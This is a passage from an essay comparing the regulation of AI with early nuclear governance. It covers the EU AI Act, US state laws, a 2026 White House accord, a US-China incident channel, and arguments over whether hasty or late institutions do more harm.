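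Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, while AI has no obvious plateau like this. If so, AI rivals may never reach a level at which both are content to stop. The superpowers, though, went on to build tens of thousands of warheads, as if they had not seen the plateau. Even where a plateau exists, countries have to recognise it and trust each other enough to stop there.

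According to an article in AI Frontiers, even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, but the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so being slightly behind is less of a disadvantage. On that view, there may never be an AI equivalent of August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and clearly crossed a threshold. According to the article, superintelligence could change this.

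Some differences make AI look like the easier case. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers of the 1940s knew less about each other than today's do and had more directly opposed interests.

### What governments had done by late 2026

It is not obvious when to start timing the response to AI. One possibility is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that calls for global governance increased after the release. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act 360 days after Hiroshima. The European Union's AI Act entered into force 610 days after ChatGPT appeared, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021. Lawyers in Washington had likewise drafted an atomic energy bill before most people knew the bomb existed.

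The European law is the strongest of the measures so far. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, and to make them restrict or withdraw a model. It can also update the Act's computation threshold without a new vote of the full parliament, which helps keep the threshold from going out of date. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

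US states acted on AI before Congress. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). These state laws have no parallel in 1946, when atomic energy was a federal monopoly from the start.

The main federal step was a voluntary White House Accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". A later president could drop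 the whole arrangement without Congress, which Truman and his successors could not have done with the AEC.

Four days before the accord, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November. The channel is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than like the UNAEC. It gives neither country any say over the other's technology, which is probably why they could agree on it quickly.

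Governments have taken over much less of AI than they had of nuclear technology by the end of 1946, and they have promised each other much less. But the EU can regulate privately owned AI in a way that would have counted as licensing under Britain's Atomic Energy Act, and the two leading rivals have at least agreed to talk before either has settled on a plan it cannot change.

### Whether a hasty institution is worse than a late one

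Chesterman describes the usual difficulty in controlling a new technology, which David Collingridge set out in 1980. Early on, a government could control the technology easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time it knows, control has become difficult and expensive. This difficulty makes it harder to argue that governments should act on AI as quickly as Congress did on the bomb.

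Haste did some harm in the American case. Senators added the Restricted Data category to the law during a spy scandal, and 80 years later nobody is certain how far it binds private citizens. They also cut Britain off from atomic information without knowing what Roosevelt had promised it. But ten months of argument improved other parts of the law. If the House had passed the army's bill after two days of hearings in October 1945, a serving general could have run the entire programme.

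MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend acting early on some matters because precedents last. They cite the Outer Space Treaty, the last significant international agreement on space, which has stood for nearly sixty years. They also suggest that countries might promise to share the benefits of superintelligence before any of them knows who will get it first, since a guaranteed fifth of the gains is worth more to most people than a one-in-five chance of all of them. But mistakes last too, as when Congress took eight years to let private companies run reactors. If AI sped up technology tenfold and legislatures kept their old pace, a mistake that took eight years to correct would last through eighty years' worth of technical change at the earlier rate.

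Waiting can also do harm. India arranged to get the reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 test before there were any inspectors to send, and the IAEA did not have a full set of rules until after five countries had tested bombs. These failures were harder to repair than a bad licensing clause, which Congress could amend, because India kept the knowledge it had gained.

That is an argument for acting early where delay would do permanent damage, and for making early rules easy to change. Congress tried to make one easier to change in 1957, when it limited Price-Anderson to licences issued over the next ten years. It has since extended the scheme to 2065, which shows that an expiry date can make legislators vote again without leading them to end the rule.
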